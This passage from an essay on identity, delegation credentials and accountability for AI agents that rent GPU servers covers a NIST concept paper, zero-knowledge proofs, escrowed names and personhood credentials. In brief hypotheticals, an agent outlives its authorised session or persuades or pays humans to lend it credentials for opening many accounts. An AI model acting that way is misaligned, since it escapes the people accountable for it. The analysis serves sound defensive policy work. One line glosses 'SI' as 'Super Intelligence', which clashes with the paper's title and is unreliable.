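| **Agent developer** | Build the system that issues credentials and shows who delegated what | The coding tool lets the founder sign a limit of one server |
| **Deployer** | Set the identity rules, and renew or replace credentials | The transcription company cancels a credential when a founder leaves |
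| **Cloud platform** | Provide a trusted environment to which credentials are tied | The host makes sure that a stolen credential won't work on another machine |

This division is sensible because each party does what it is best placed to do. The group also tells organisations to decide what happens to an agent's credentials if it outlives the session in which somebody authorised it, which is how an agent might become abandoned. But none of these duties requires the host to verify the transcription company's legal identity, so a shell company would pass.

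The US standards institute, NIST, is at an earlier stage. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, published a draft concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. They propose building a working example from existing standards such as OAuth and SPIFFE and then publishing a practical guide. They ask the public how an agent could prove its authority and convey what it intends to do, and how to tie its actions to a human's approval.

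The project would start with agents inside a company that controls both the agents and the systems they use. Booth and colleagues leave agents from untrusted outside sources for possible later work. To a GPU host, a new customer's agent is an untrusted outside agent. The guide could therefore help the transcription company manage its own agent long before it helped a host decide whether to serve that agent.

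Interest is certainly high. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference talk in November, reported more than 600 formal responses to the paper. The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, has a summary of the comments but still describes the project as only a possibility. ("SI" is short for "Super Intelligence", as in the export rule.)

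Dishonest buyers and careless developers can ignore voluntary standards. Some popular agents already disregard the files in which site owners ask bots to stay away. Supporters can answer that lawmakers can't sensibly require a credential until hosts agree on its form. Otsuka and colleagues found no standard that covers an agent's identity from creation to retirement, so this preparatory work is necessary even if it restrains few bad actors by itself.

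### Proving that somebody stands behind an agent

Identity checks create files that thieves want. In 2025 the chat service Discord said that photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents might have been exposed through an outside support company. A group of exiled journalists might rent the same GPU as the transcription company to process interviews with witnesses, and a leaked customer list could then put people in danger as well as expose them to fraud.

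A host often has no immediate use for a name. It wants to know that somebody reliable has checked the buyer, that the buyer isn't under sanctions, and that there is a way to reach and punish the buyer if necessary. Cryptographers can provide much of this with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For the transcription company, it could work like this:

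1. The company's bank checks its identity and signs a credential containing its name, its country and the date of the check. The credential also contains a secret number, which the bank signs without seeing.
2. When the agent orders a server, the company's software produces a proof that it holds an unexpired credential from an approved bank and that its country is not under embargo. The host can check the proof without seeing the name.
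3. The software combines the secret number with the host's name to make a pseudonym. The company always has the same pseudonym at this host and a different one at every other host.
4. The proof also covers the agent's public key, so nobody can attach it to a different agent.

If the server sends spam, the host can ban the pseudonym, and the company can't simply return under a new one. Two hosts that compare records can't tell that they share a customer, and the bank doesn't learn where the company buys compute. Sanctions checks work similarly if the bank keeps its screening up to date.

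The company can easily lose this privacy. If it pays with a business card, its payment records may identify it even if the proof does not. A provider that accepted the proof in place of a name would also break India's directions and would not meet the American proposal of 2024.

Deliberately giving a customer different pseudonyms at different companies also makes split orders harder to detect, because private set intersection needs an identifier that is the same in both companies' records. One solution is for the issuer to give each customer a fixed monthly supply of anonymous, single-use tokens, each good for a certain amount of computing. A buyer could spread the tokens over ten hosts but couldn't exceed the total. Larger customers would have to ask for more and explain why.

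### Revealing the name after an incident

The simplest way to hold an anonymous buyer responsible is to have a third party keep the buyer's name. Blycha and colleagues do this in AULA. Anyone can look up an agent in the public register, but only the registrar holds the owner's name, which it discloses as the law of its country provides. How well this protected the exiled journalists would depend heavily on the country. A single registrar also keeps all the names in one place, where they could be stolen or the registrar could be pressured to reveal them.

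In a more careful arrangement, the company would encrypt the customer's name so that any two of three keyholders, perhaps a court, the registrar and a privacy regulator, must cooperate to read it. A further zero-knowledge proof would show the host that the encrypted name is the one the bank checked. If the server attacks a payroll firm, the host would send the encrypted name and its evidence to the keyholders, who would decide whether to decrypt the name.

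This could take weeks, but the delay matters less because the host can switch off the server without knowing whose it is. The name is needed for the lawsuit and for finding the agent's other copies. In case B, the host needs to reach the founder sooner to ask whether she wanted twenty servers. The bank or registrar could forward the question to her without telling the host who she is.

Deciding what justifies opening the seal is harder. An attack on a payroll firm surely does, and an unpaid $20 bill probably doesn't. Once the keyholders exist, police forces, copyright owners and foreign governments will want them to open seals. A law could list the permitted reasons, require evidence and make the keyholders tell the customer afterwards. Even so, the journalists would have to trust that two of the three keyholders would refuse an improper request.

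### What personhood credentials add

A personhood credential shows that its holder is a real person without revealing who they are. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues proposed two requirements for it in 2024. An issuer gives each person at most one credential, and neither the issuer nor the websites that accept it can trace where that person uses it. The issuer might be a government that checks passports or a company such as World, which scans people's eyes and has at times had to stop scanning in countries including Spain and Kenya.

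These credentials are good at limiting the number of accounts. If a host allowed one account per credential, an agent could no longer open a thousand accounts with a thousand email addresses. An agent in case D would have to persuade or pay a human to lend it a credential for each account. A host could also ban a person without knowing their identity, although someone with credentials from several issuers could return a few times by using a different one each time.

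But a personhood credential alone doesn't identify anyone the host could sue. It contains no legal name or address, and it doesn't show that the person works for the transcription company or has agreed to pay. It also doesn't show what the agent is allowed to do, so it doesn't help in case B. In case C, it wouldn't distinguish the hacker from the founder, since both are real people. The host would still need a delegation credential to establish the agent's limits and a sealed name to hold someone accountable.

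### Who would be shut out and where trade might go

Strict checks are hardest on people with missing or unusual documents. The World Bank estimates that roughly 800 million people have no official proof of identity. Others are too young to sign a contract, or belong to a volunteer project with no legal form. Even the transcription company would have struggled before it was incorporated. A founder could have rented the server in her own name, but then she would have been personally responsible for it. Even a fairly accurate check would turn away many people whose documents were in order.

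Providers can soften this by allowing small purchases without documents and letting a human review failed checks. A university could hold an account for its students and answer for what they do, much as an employer does for its staff. This would help people who belong to an institution, but probably not the exiled journalists.

Buyers, especially those who value privacy, may also go elsewhere. To prevent this, Egan and Heim want America's allies to adopt matching rules and create a body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering and lists countries that fall short. As a last resort, the United States could refuse to export chips to countries that don't cooperate. That threat would worry someone planning a large data center more than a small host that already owns its GPUs.

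The smallest buyers have the most reason to leave. If the paperwork takes an hour of the founder's time, worth $50, it adds a third to the cost of her $150 rental. A company performing 10²⁵ operations at the same hourly price would spend about $8.7 million, so it would hardly notice the cost of the paperwork, and few hosts could serve it anyway. Checking only large customers therefore drives away less business than checking everyone, but it could miss an agent in case D, which would probably be a small customer too.

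Agents could speed up this movement even if no one intends to avoid the rules. If the founder asks for the cheapest GPU available immediately, her agent may well choose a host abroad that doesn't check who its customers are. She could prevent this by limiting the agent to approved hosts, but she would have to know that the difference between hosts mattered.
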